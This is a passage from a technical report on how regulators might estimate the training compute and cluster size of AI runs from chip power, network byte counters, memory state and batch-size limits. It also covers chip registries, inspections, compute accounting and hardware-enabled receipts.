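Another experiment from 2026 tried to estimate training compute directly from outside measurements, without access to the training code. The researcher used two older Nvidia chips, V100s, connected by NVLink. The available signals were the chips' power consumption, their memory activity and the bytes they exchanged over NVLink.

The estimator starts from the energy the chips use beyond their idle consumption. It subtracts the estimated energy for memory traffic, NVLink traffic and fixed overhead, and divides the rest by the energy needed for a trillion operations:

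compute ≈ (net energy − memory energy − NVLink energy − overhead) / energy per operation.

To calibrate these energy values, the researcher ran 88 small training workloads ten times each. The workloads differed in model size and shape, text length and batch size. Each of 200 trials used a random two thirds of the workloads for calibration and the rest for testing. The researcher used PyTorch's count of the operations as the correct value.

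| Signals used | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and NVLink bytes | 15.1 percent |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1 percent |
| Power alone | 12.9 percent |

Leaving out the NVLink bytes made no difference to the estimate, and also leaving out memory activity improved it. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4 percent, but the researcher didn't report how much the NVLink bytes contributed.

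The result fits the argument that byte counts are a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip does. In these workloads, longer texts or larger batches added operations to each step without adding gradients. Power consumption rises with the chip's work, so it can reflect those extra operations.

However, the test is fairly weak evidence about byte counters, because the main estimator used the NVLink bytes only to correct the energy figure. It did not derive compute from the bytes themselves, for instance by first working out the model's size. The correction didn't help, but that may only mean that sending data over NVLink takes little energy compared with the arithmetic.

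The experiment also couldn't test the effect of cluster size, because every workload ran on the same two chips. The researcher measured the power of both and added the results. In a run of unknown size, a power reading from one chip would have the same limitation as that chip's operation counter. In the 70-billion-parameter example, it could at best give the 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP that each chip performs on either cluster.

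## Clues to cluster size that a single chip does hold

A chip sends almost the same number of bytes in a group of 1,024 chips as in one of 16,384, but the size of each message, the duration of each all-reduce and the contents of the chip's memory can all depend on N, the number of chips in the synchronising group. Other clues limit N indirectly, because some training runs would waste so much compute that a developer would be unlikely to choose them. Most of the examples below use the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, with 2-byte values, full sharding, 8,192 tokens per chip and 300,000 steps.

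### The small gap in the byte total

In a ring, the factor (N − 1)/N makes each chip send slightly less than the round multiple of the payload, k × M. The gap is exactly 1/N of that multiple, so someone who knew k × M could solve for N:

N = 1 / (1 − bytes sent / (k × M)).

The difficulty is how small the gap becomes:

| Group sizes to tell apart | Difference in bytes sent per chip |
|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 7.1 percent |
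| 64 and 128 | 0.8 percent |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 0.05 percent |
| 16,384 and 32,768 | 0.003 percent |

Telling 1,024 chips from 2,048 requires knowing the payload to better than 0.05 percent, but link overhead alone adds a few percent to the traffic. A longer record doesn't help, because the overhead grows in proportion to the total.

The method could work for a published model, whose parameter count is known exactly, if the counter recorded only payload. Otherwise it can at best tell a group of 8 chips from a group of 16, and it is useless for clusters large enough to matter to a regulator.

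### Message sizes

A ring of N chips cuts each payload into N pieces, so the pieces shrink as the ring grows. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 equal layers, each layer takes up 1.75 gigabytes. When the software synchronises one layer at a time, a piece is 1.71 megabytes on 1,024 chips and 107 kilobytes on 16,384. Someone who knew the size of a layer and saw the size of the pieces could divide the first by the second to get the number of chips in the ring.

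NCCL usually breaks the pieces up further, because each of its parallel channels passes its share of the data through a buffer. With the protocol for large transfers, Hu and colleagues explain, this buffer has eight slots of 512 KiB, or about 524 kilobytes each. A piece larger than a slot has to travel in several parts, most of them the same size whatever N is. A smaller piece leaves its slot partly empty, and the size of the message then depends on N. With eight channels, the figures for one layer would be roughly:

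| Chips (N) | Piece of one layer | Piece per channel | Largest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 27.3 MB | 3.4 MB | 524 KB (full slot) |
| 256 | 6.8 MB | 854 KB | 524 KB (full slot) |
| 1,024 | 1.7 MB | 214 KB | 214 KB |
| 2,048 | 854 KB | 107 KB | 107 KB |
| 16,384 | 107 KB | 13 KB | 13 KB |

Because the slots are fixed, message size does not depend on N up to about 400 chips, except in the shorter message that carries the remainder. On larger clusters, message size depends on the product of N and the number of channels. NCCL uses fewer channels for small messages, since partly empty slots waste network capacity. A message of 107 kilobytes could come from 2,048 chips with eight channels or from 16,384 chips with one.

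A reader who also knew the layer size and the number of channels could therefore work out N from a log of individual messages, but not from a byte total, because a chip that sends smaller pieces also sends more of them.

### How long an all-reduce takes

Each of the 2(N − 1) rounds of a ring all-reduce adds a small delay, a, to the time the data itself needs:

time ≈ 2(N − 1) × a + bytes sent / bandwidth.

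In a binary tree, the delay is only about 2 × log₂ N × a. The next table applies both formulas to a plain all-reduce of one 1.75-gigabyte layer, with 6 microseconds per hop and a network speed of 25 gigabytes per second:

| Chips (N) | Delay in a ring | Delay in a tree | Time for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12 ms | 0.12 ms | 140 ms |
| 2,048 | 25 ms | 0.13 ms | 140 ms |
| 16,384 | 197 ms | 0.17 ms | 140 ms |

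For a ring, the total time differs by about 8 percent between 1,024 and 2,048 chips, which is far easier to measure than the 0.05 percent difference in bytes. For a tree, the time differs by less than 0.01 percent.

Even with a ring, working out the number of chips from the total delay requires knowing the delay per hop. Hu and colleagues put it at about 1 microsecond for NCCL's fastest protocol and 6 for its slowest, so a total delay of 12 milliseconds could mean about 6,100 chips with the fastest or 1,024 with the slowest. Hops inside a server are also faster than hops between servers. Hu and colleagues considered giving a formula for NCCL's running time but decided against it because too many such factors affect the result.

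In a real training run, chips also wait for the slowest member of the group, share the network with other traffic, and send data while they calculate, which can hide the delay completely. And NCCL tends to switch from rings to trees when the ring's delay becomes a problem, so the clue is weaker on the clusters where the delay would otherwise be largest.

Timing works best as a deliberate test. Someone who could run ring all-reduces of two known data sizes on an otherwise idle cluster could separate the fixed delay from the transfer time and roughly estimate N. A fast result would also set an upper limit on N. At 1 microsecond per hop, a ring that finishes in 20 milliseconds has at most about 10,000 members. A byte counter read ten times a second is too coarse for these measurements.

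### Neighbours and ranks

A chip in a ring receives data from one neighbour and sends it to another, whether the group has four chips or 16,384. In NCCL's double binary trees, almost every chip has four links. A chip may have more neighbours if different channels use different rings, but the number of channels depends mainly on the hardware and the message size.

The butterfly method is an exception, since each chip exchanges data with ten partners in a group of 1,024 and fourteen in a group of 16,384. Expert parallelism is another, because a chip sends tokens to all the chips that share the experts. The number of partners gives the size of the expert group, which may be a small fraction of the chips in the run.

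Counting neighbours is therefore a poor way to find N, the number of chips in the group, but the software on the chip has N because it needs it to divide a payload into N pieces. NCCL gives each chip in a group a rank from 0 to N − 1, and Hu and colleagues describe how the GPU loads data about the group at the start of each operation. Anyone who can read that data doesn't need to analyse the traffic to find N. A rank alone sets a minimum, since a chip with rank 5,000 must belong to a group of at least 5,001.

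This gives the size of the group, not G, the number of chips in the run. In Meta's larger setup for Llama 3.1 405B, the group had 128 members, while the run used 16,384 chips.

### Stored model state

Full sharding divides 16 bytes of model state per parameter among the chips:

stored state per chip = 16 × P / N.

For 70 billion parameters, that is 1.1 gigabytes on 1,024 chips, 547 megabytes on 2,048 and 68 megabytes on 16,384. Unlike the byte count, this amount halves every time N doubles.

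Cluster size would still be hard to infer from total memory use, because other data takes up much more space. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, processing 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, needs about 60 gigabytes for activations, or 8 if the chip recomputes most of them. A temporary buffer for combining gradients can take another 6 gigabytes. In extreme cases, more than 30 percent of the memory was free but in fragments too small to use. For the 70-billion-parameter model, gathering a single layer temporarily takes 1.75 gigabytes, more than each chip's permanent share on 1,024 chips.

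An itemised list of what the memory holds is much more useful. Suppose it shows that the chip permanently stores 68.4 million parameters, and the byte counter implies 70 billion for the whole model. Dividing the total by the chip's share gives about 1,024 chips. A 5 percent error in the model size would shift this answer by only about 5 percent, so ordinary link overhead would not change it much.

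Apart from reading N directly, this is the best way to get it from a single chip, but the result depends on how the developer shards the model. With hybrid sharding, the result is the number of chips that share one copy, often eight. With plain data parallelism, each chip stores everything, so the division gives 1. Memory capacity also sets a minimum. The model's full state takes up 1.12 terabytes, so at least fourteen 80-gigabyte chips have to share it if they keep it all in their own memory.

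### Arithmetic per byte

An operation counter and a byte counter on the same chip together give T, the number of tokens each replica processes per step. For a dense model, dividing the chip's 6 × P × T operations per step by its k × s × P bytes removes the model size:

FLOP / bytes = 6 × T / (k × s).

In the example, k is 3 and s is 2, so the ratio equals T, and 8,192 operations per byte means 8,192 tokens. The formula also works when the developer splits each replica over several chips, because each chip's arithmetic and gradient traffic shrink by the same factor. The byte count must then exclude activation traffic.

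Several common practices distort the result:

- Recomputing activations adds about a third to the arithmetic, so 8,192 tokens would look like 10,900.
- If full sharding repeats its traffic for eight micro-batches and the reader assumes one, the result is an eighth of the true T.
- For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula mixes active and total parameters. With Kimi K3, it would give a value of T that is 27 times too low.

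T doesn't contain N, but it connects the number of replicas to the global batch:

number of replicas = global batch / T.

If the developer has a reason to keep the global batch below some limit, the number of replicas has a limit too.

### How large a batch is useful

Each batch gives an estimate of the gradient for all possible training text, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. While the batch is small, doubling it roughly halves the number of steps needed, so the total compute stays about the same. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text to each step helps little. The critical batch size is the point where the returns begin to diminish, as *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) explains.

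Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express this with a formula that follows from work at OpenAI in 2018:

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit).

B is the global batch size in tokens, D is the amount of text a model needs to reach a given level of error, and D_min is the smallest possible value of D. At the critical batch size, B_crit, D is twice D_min.

Developers can exceed this limit, but with diminishing returns. Raising the batch size from B_crit to eight times B_crit cuts the number of steps by 44 percent, but it raises the amount of training text from 2 to 9 times the minimum, so the run needs 4.5 times as much compute. Most developers would consider that a bad trade, but one with plenty of chips and little time might accept it.

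Researchers also define the critical batch size differently. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would predict. Under the formula above, 20 percent extra text corresponds to a batch size of one fifth of B_crit, so two teams could report figures that differ by a factor of five for the same model.

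Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on model size. For a run of 100 billion tokens, they forecast a critical batch size of 4,973 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 2.5 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues used a different training method and found nearly the same rate of growth. In their results, the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, so 16 times as much text allows a batch about four times as large.

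Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the limit changes during training. They continued training each saved version of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at several batch sizes. The largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the error was close to zero at the start of training, then grew quickly and levelled off at around 16.8 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each).

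Newer results suggest that the limit is often higher. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), models trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' forecast, extrapolated to that much text, would put the critical batch size at about 0.9 million tokens, although the two studies used different criteria.

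The optimiser, the method that turns gradients into parameter updates, also matters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, compares the widely used AdamW with two newer optimisers, Muon and SOAP. Muon and SOAP trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. In one test on a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, Muon reached a lower error with a batch of about 50 million tokens than AdamW did with 25 million. Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate large batches better because each expert sees only part of the batch. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert sees about 3 percent of the tokens on average.

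*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) questions the formula. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of a run. Zhou and colleagues found that during this phase, a larger batch at first needs more text than a smaller one to reach a given error, but later needs less. The formula doesn't allow for this reversal.

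Forecasts of the best batch size also differ for large runs. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) estimates that the batch size with the lowest error is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. That gives 7 million tokens for a run of 2.5 trillion tokens and 33 million for a run of 40 trillion. An earlier DeepSeek formula, which the paper lists for comparison, gives 29 million and 196 million for the same runs.

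### From a batch limit to a chip limit

Suppose a reader has established that the 70-billion-parameter model trained for 300,000 steps with 8,192 tokens per chip. The batch sizes that Merrill and Khona and their colleagues tested would imply these limits:

| Largest plausible global batch | Most chips | Most training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million tokens (level reached by the OLMo models) | 2,048 | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
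| 75 million tokens (Muon, run of 3 trillion tokens) | 9,155 | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 million tokens (largest batch with Muon and SOAP) | 12,207 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The three limits differ by a factor of six and fall on both sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical run on 16,384 chips, with its batch of 134 million tokens, exceeds all three, but a developer could still physically carry it out. The method can therefore show that a larger run would probably have been wasteful, but not that the developer stayed below the threshold.

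If a replica occupies several chips, the reader also needs to know how many. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, each replica occupied 128 chips and processed 131,072 tokens per step. A batch limit of 100 million tokens would allow 762 replicas, or about 97,500 chips, six times the real number. A limit of 16.8 million tokens gives exactly 16,384 chips, but only because that was Meta's actual batch size.

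The beginning of a run might give a tighter limit. Because the useful batch is small at first, Khona and colleagues started some runs with 256 sequences of 8,192 tokens and increased the batch in stages. If each replica needs at least one sequence, at most 256 replicas can work on that first batch. A reader who knew that a run had started with such a small batch could therefore use a log from the first steps to rule out a very large cluster at that point. More chips could still have joined later, as they did when the Apertus team doubled its servers and its batch together.

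### Tokens per parameter

The last clue is what developers usually do. If a model trains on r tokens per parameter, then D = r × P, and the formula for a dense model becomes

C ≈ 6 × r × P².

The reader may be able to get P from the byte counter, and could then assume a typical value for r. The best-known value is 20, which Bergsma and colleagues describe as the ratio that reaches a given error with the least training compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this ratio gives 1.4 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

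Many developers go well beyond 20, because a smaller model with more training costs less to run afterwards. Bergsma and colleagues themselves studied ratios from 20 to 1,280. The ratios below come from Meta's 2024 model, two open models from 2025 and two of Khona and colleagues' experimental models from 2026:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
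| Llama 3.1 405B | about 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| Nvidia test model, 72 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 14 | 125 |
| Nvidia test model, 30 billion parameters | 3 trillion | 100 | 1,000 |

At Apertus's ratio of tokens to parameters, training a dense model with 70 billion parameters would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 11 times the estimate from the rule of 20. At 1,280 tokens per parameter, it would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would cross the EU's threshold at about 340 tokens per parameter.

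Because the formula squares P, the fourfold range of model sizes that fits a reading of 280 gigabytes per step becomes a sixteenfold range in the compute estimate. Any uncertainty about r would widen that range further.

The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models. Assuming 20 training tokens for each of Kimi K2's 1 trillion total parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times the figure based on its active parameters and actual number of training tokens.

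The ratio can also be combined with the number of steps, n, and the tokens per replica, T, to estimate the number of chips. If each chip is its own replica,

N = r × P / (n × T).

For the 70-billion-parameter model, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 570 chips, and a ratio of 214 gives about 6,100. The two hypothetical runs use 36 tokens per parameter on 1,024 chips and 575 on 16,384. Developers have trained models at ratios close to each of these.

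## What chip counts and aggregation must add

The records of a single chip can narrow down the size of a training run, but a total requires information from outside that chip. Someone could add up the operations of every chip, multiply the operations of one typical chip by the number of chips, or use the combined bytes of all the chips to work out how many there are. In the table, F is the number of operations one chip performs during the run:

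| Method | Calculation | Counter readings | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up operations | C = F₁ + F₂ + … + F_G | Operations on every chip | List of the chips in the run, with start and end times |
| Scale up one chip | C = F × G | Operations on one typical chip | Number of chips, and evidence that they did similar work |
| Add up bytes | N = 1 + total bytes / (2M), then G, then C = F × G | Bytes from the whole synchronising group, and operations on one chip | Gradient payload and chips per replica |

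### Adding up or scaling up operations

Adding up the operation counters is the most direct method, because it doesn't require the model's size, the batch size or the chips' utilisation. In the example with 70 billion parameters and 16,384 chips, each counter would show 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP, and the sum would be 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing from the list, the total is 5 percent too low. That error is small, but it can't be detected from the total alone, and neither can a larger one. A list with only 9,700 of the 16,384 chips would put the total right at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of well above it. The counters also include any other work the chips did between the two readings, and any activations they recomputed, which could raise the total for the same run to 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

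Scaling up one chip's compute to the whole cluster takes much less data, but the chip has to be typical. In the 12-layer model that Avesani and colleagues split unevenly over eight pipeline stages, some chips held two layers and others one. Ignoring the work on the vocabulary, scaling up a two-layer chip would overestimate the total compute by a third, and scaling up a one-layer chip would underestimate it by a third. Averaging a random sample of chips reduces this error. If the chips' totals typically differ from the average by 20 percent, the mean of 100 randomly chosen chips is usually within 2 to 4 percent of it.

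The number of chips may also change during the run, as it did when SK Telecom went from 1,024 to 1,536. Multiplying by 1,536 would count 512 chips for days before they were added. Multiplying total chip-hours by the measured operations per chip-hour avoids this error.

### Working out the number of chips from total bytes

A ring or tree all-reduce sends 2M(N − 1) bytes in total, so

N = 1 + total bytes / (2M).

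In the earlier example with 8 billion parameters, where M is 16 gigabytes, a total of 32,736 gigabytes in one step gives

N = 1 + 32,736 / 32 = 1,024.

With full sharding, the divisor is 3M. A 5 percent error in the total bytes causes only about a 5 percent error in N.

If some counters are missing, the formula gives roughly the number of counters included, not the size of the group. This is because every chip in a ring sends almost exactly 2M, and the formula divides the sum by 2M. Suppose the reader has counters from only 1,000 of the 1,024 chips. Each chip sent 31.97 gigabytes, the total is 31,969 gigabytes, and the formula gives 1,000.02. In theory the extra 0.02 shows that counters are missing, since it equals the missing share of the group (24 out of 1,024), but to use it the reader would have to know the payload to within about two parts in 100,000.

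The method is therefore useful only if the total comes from somewhere other than a list of chips. Network switches are the obvious place, because they carry the traffic of every chip connected to them, whether or not it is on anyone's list. But the result then depends on which ports the reader adds up:

| What the total covers | Total for one step | Calculated N |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing bytes of all 1,024 chips | 32,736 GB | 1,024 |
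| Outgoing bytes of 1,000 chips | 31,969 GB | 1,000 |
| Outgoing and incoming bytes of all chips | 65,472 GB | 2,047 |
| All chips, with 5 percent link overhead | 34,373 GB | 1,075 |
| Only the links leaving each 8-chip server | 4,092 GB | 129 |
| Only the links leaving each 32-chip rack | 1,023 GB | 33 |

The last two rows are for a ring that passes through all the chips in a server or rack before moving on. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion in shared training clusters, describes a job's gradient traffic as one flow into a rack and one flow out, however many of the job's chips are inside. Adding up the traffic between racks therefore counts racks instead of chips. Adding up the port counters of every switch that a transfer crosses causes the opposite error, because it counts the same transfer more than once.

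Even with the right ports, the total includes more than gradients. Avesani and colleagues point out that congestion control and retransmissions add to network traffic. Pipeline activations add more. In *MonkeyTree*, the gradient and parameter traffic on the network was 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model. Counting the pipeline traffic as gradient traffic would overestimate N by about 13 percent for the Llama model and 3 percent for the GPT model.

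*SAKURAONE* (2026), a report on a cluster for developing language models, shows how hard it can be to assign switch traffic to a single job. One job ran in two sections of the network, but only one section had counters available, so the recorded peak of 45.2 gigabytes per second included only part of the job's traffic. Readings for a second job were too high because a third job, on six servers, was using the same section.

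### From the group to the whole run

Under model parallelism, N is still not the number of chips in the run. For Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, dividing one group's total bytes by the payload of its slice gives N = 128.

Adding up the gradient bytes of all 16,384 chips and dividing by the whole model's payload also gives 128, because there are 128 times as many groups but each handles only 1/128 of the model. In both cases the formula counts replicas. To get the cluster size, the reader has to multiply by the 128 chips in each replica, a figure that must come from the training software's settings or from a map of which chips exchange data. With expert parallelism, the calculation needs two group sizes.

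Once G is known, the reader still has to multiply it by one chip's operations. Adding up bytes is therefore a way to get the number of chips for the scaling method, but counting the chips is more direct if someone can do it.

### Why a site's chip count is only an upper limit

All three methods depend on facts that cannot be learned from one chip: how many chips exist, which of them worked on the same run, how long they worked on it, and whether the list of chips is complete. Counting the chips in a data centre establishes only the first of these, and only for that site.

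A site with 100,000 chips that each run at 400 TFLOP/s could perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, more than three times California's threshold. With the same number of chips, the operator could use all of those operations to train one model, train 100 models with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of which would reach even the European threshold, or do no training and answer users' questions instead.

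On shared clusters, a typical job can use far fewer chips than the site has. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined records of 500,000 jobs on one such cluster and found that single-H100 jobs accounted for 43 percent of demand and single-A100 jobs for another 38 percent. The records included each job's utilisation and how it ended, but not which model it used. Only 903 jobs were recognisable as using vLLM, a popular program for running trained language models.

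The upper limit applies to the work done at the site, not to the whole run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so they recommend tracking chips instead of looking for large data centres.

### Finding the chips that worked together

Chips in the same run have to exchange data, so records of who communicates with whom can show which chips belong together, but the usual network counters don't contain this information. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) reports that profiling tools from Nvidia and AMD give total traffic for a system's network cards but can't attribute it to a particular GPU or program. The paper's tool logs individual network operations and reconstructs which endpoints are connected across servers. On 1,024 GPUs, it slowed down AMD's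 communication library by less than 2 percent. The tool has to run alongside the training software, so it depends on the operator's cooperation.

LLMPrism, the tool that finds training steps in switch records, can also sort chips into jobs. In tests on real training jobs, it did so with 100 percent accuracy from one minute of records. It can also separate pipeline traffic from gradient traffic. Together, these results are strong evidence that an operator with complete switch records can supply two of the missing numbers, G and the number of chips per replica. These results don't show how well the method would work with gaps in the records, such as the missing section in *SAKURAONE*.

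Some operators may already have a list of which servers belong to each training workload. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes a network design for training across several data centres, which gives each workload its own network identifier to keep customers apart. In a test, servers could reach only those with the same identifier. The table of identifiers also records which servers belong to which workload.

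A single run may be split across several cloud accounts or providers, and no provider's records cover all of it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect such splitting. It relies on information that cloud providers mostly have already: the hardware each customer reserved and for how long, the bandwidth between servers, the data entering and leaving the cluster, and the customer's identity. Providers would first classify each workload as training, inference or unrelated to AI. They would then report large workloads to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names, so that somebody could add up the workloads that belong together.

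Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on scenarios which assume, for example, that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. Providers also share such reports only to a limited extent so far. The classification step has better support. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, though only where customers had no reason to disguise their work.

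### Snapshots from a sample of chips

Inspectors may not need readings from every chip if one chip can lead them to the records of the whole run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip's firmware save, at random times, a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the inspector gets a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The developer must also keep a training transcript with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. If an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must present a transcript showing the training that produced the hashed weights.

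On its own, such a snapshot has the same limitation as a byte counter. Shavit notes that an inspector with one slice of the weights doesn't know how many other slices there are. The transcript covers the entire run, including the total compute, so it provides the missing information.

The number of inspections depends on how likely a randomly chosen chip is to hold evidence. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula amounts to

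inspections per year = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × t))),

where p is the desired chance of finding the run, q is the share of the developer's chips that worked on it, f is the number of snapshots per day, and t is the number of days between rounds of inspection.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP if they work at full speed. Then q is 0.314 percent. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. A random chip therefore has a 0.298 percent chance of holding evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss is 0.99702^n, which falls to 10 percent after 771 inspections, or about 63 a month.

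| Size of the run | Chips needed for a year | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections per year, 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs need fewer inspections because they occupy a larger share of the chips. The guarantee covers runs of at least twice the listed size, since snapshots taken before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation.

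Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need if it covered 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

These figures assume that inspectors can draw their sample from all of the developer's chips. If the list leaves out some chips, inspectors will not find the snapshots on those chips, however many of the others they inspect. Shavit therefore combines the snapshots with tracking of chip ownership. Another open problem is how to check a transcript reliably without repeating the whole training run.

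### Limits on how many chips can work together

A regulator could also limit the size of the group instead of measuring it. Ansari describes a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues at RAND called the "fixed set", in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with authorised chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast links inside and a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough for the text that users exchange with a finished model but too slow for the gradients of a training run.

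Sending text takes far less data than combining gradients across pods. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second for communication outside the pod. If the whole pod shared that limit, it could still send about 250 million tokens of text per second at 4 bytes each. But combining the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model with other pods would mean sending about 280 gigabytes per step, which would take 280 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds for the arithmetic in the earlier example.

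Within a pod, the fixed number of chips limits compute. At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, 128 chips can perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, about a sixth of the European threshold. A regulator who trusted the limit wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. It is uncertain how long the limit would remain effective, because newer training methods need less and less bandwidth. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would stop the largest training runs and still permit other scientific computing.

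### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" deals with duration. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run.

For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 400 TFLOP/s per chip takes 6.9 million. If the verifier has confirmed jobs that used 16 million chip-hours, the remaining 5.6 million are too few for the run at that speed. But at an H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the run would take only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the verifier would have to confirm at least 18.8 million, or 87 percent of the total, to rule it out. The accounting must also cover all of a developer's sites, since unexplained hours at several of them could add up to a large run.

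The verifier might confirm an entry by repeating part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust. It might also classify jobs from measurements such as power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the operator is a government that wants to hide something. Their method can establish an upper limit on undeclared training without identifying the chips used in any particular run.

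### Receipts that follow the model

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would record compute during training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two components, a processor that monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules, and an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In one version, the processor replaces the chip's network card, so all data to and from other servers passes through it.

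*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a system that would issue a receipt for the operations behind each intermediate result. A verifier could follow the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting point and add up the operations. The receipts would cover every chip that contributed, so the verifier wouldn't need a separate list of the chips in the run.

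The difficult part is avoiding double counting. After an all-reduce across 1,024 chips, every chip holds the same summed gradients, and all 1,024 contributed to them. If each chip's receipt listed all the work behind the sum, a verifier who added up the receipts would count every operation 1,024 times. The receipts therefore have to record in some detail where each operation's output went.

A chain of receipts could separate a model's training from other work on the same chips, which operation counters alone can't do. It would also leave out experiments that contributed nothing to the final model, which is close to what the European Commission's rules require. But the receipts exist only for chips with the necessary hardware. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that building the system into new chips, and replacing older chips with them in the largest training runs, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.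 Adding components to existing chips would be faster.

### Is the list of chips complete?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions about undeclared computing. The first is whether known data centres were used for something their owners didn't declare, which compute accounting can address. The second is whether anyone has data centres or large collections of chips that they haven't declared, which no measurement on a declared chip can answer.

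Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

The intercepting devices resemble a byte counter but would also have access to the data, which an analyst could compare with the declared training run. The layers that rely on people need no new technology and could also reveal a hidden data centre, but their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues designed the system for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so it might not detect smaller ones.

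A registry gives each chip an identity at the factory and records where it goes. This is more practical for AI chips than for most goods, since fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to Ansari. Older chips are harder to cover. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them and that governments might be unable to locate them.

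US export law provides part of such a registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the system as of September 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, has the quantities and recipients listed in licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips companies have shipped to a customer over time, but not how many are at a site today. Only foreign data centres with a special status, called Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Inspectors can compare serial numbers at a site with the bureau's records, but visits are expensive and the bureau has few staff.

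A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but list it among the methods that export enforcement didn't yet use. Location checks can show that a registered chip is still where it should be, but not whether it is training a model or which other chips it is working with.

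### How close the mechanisms are to use

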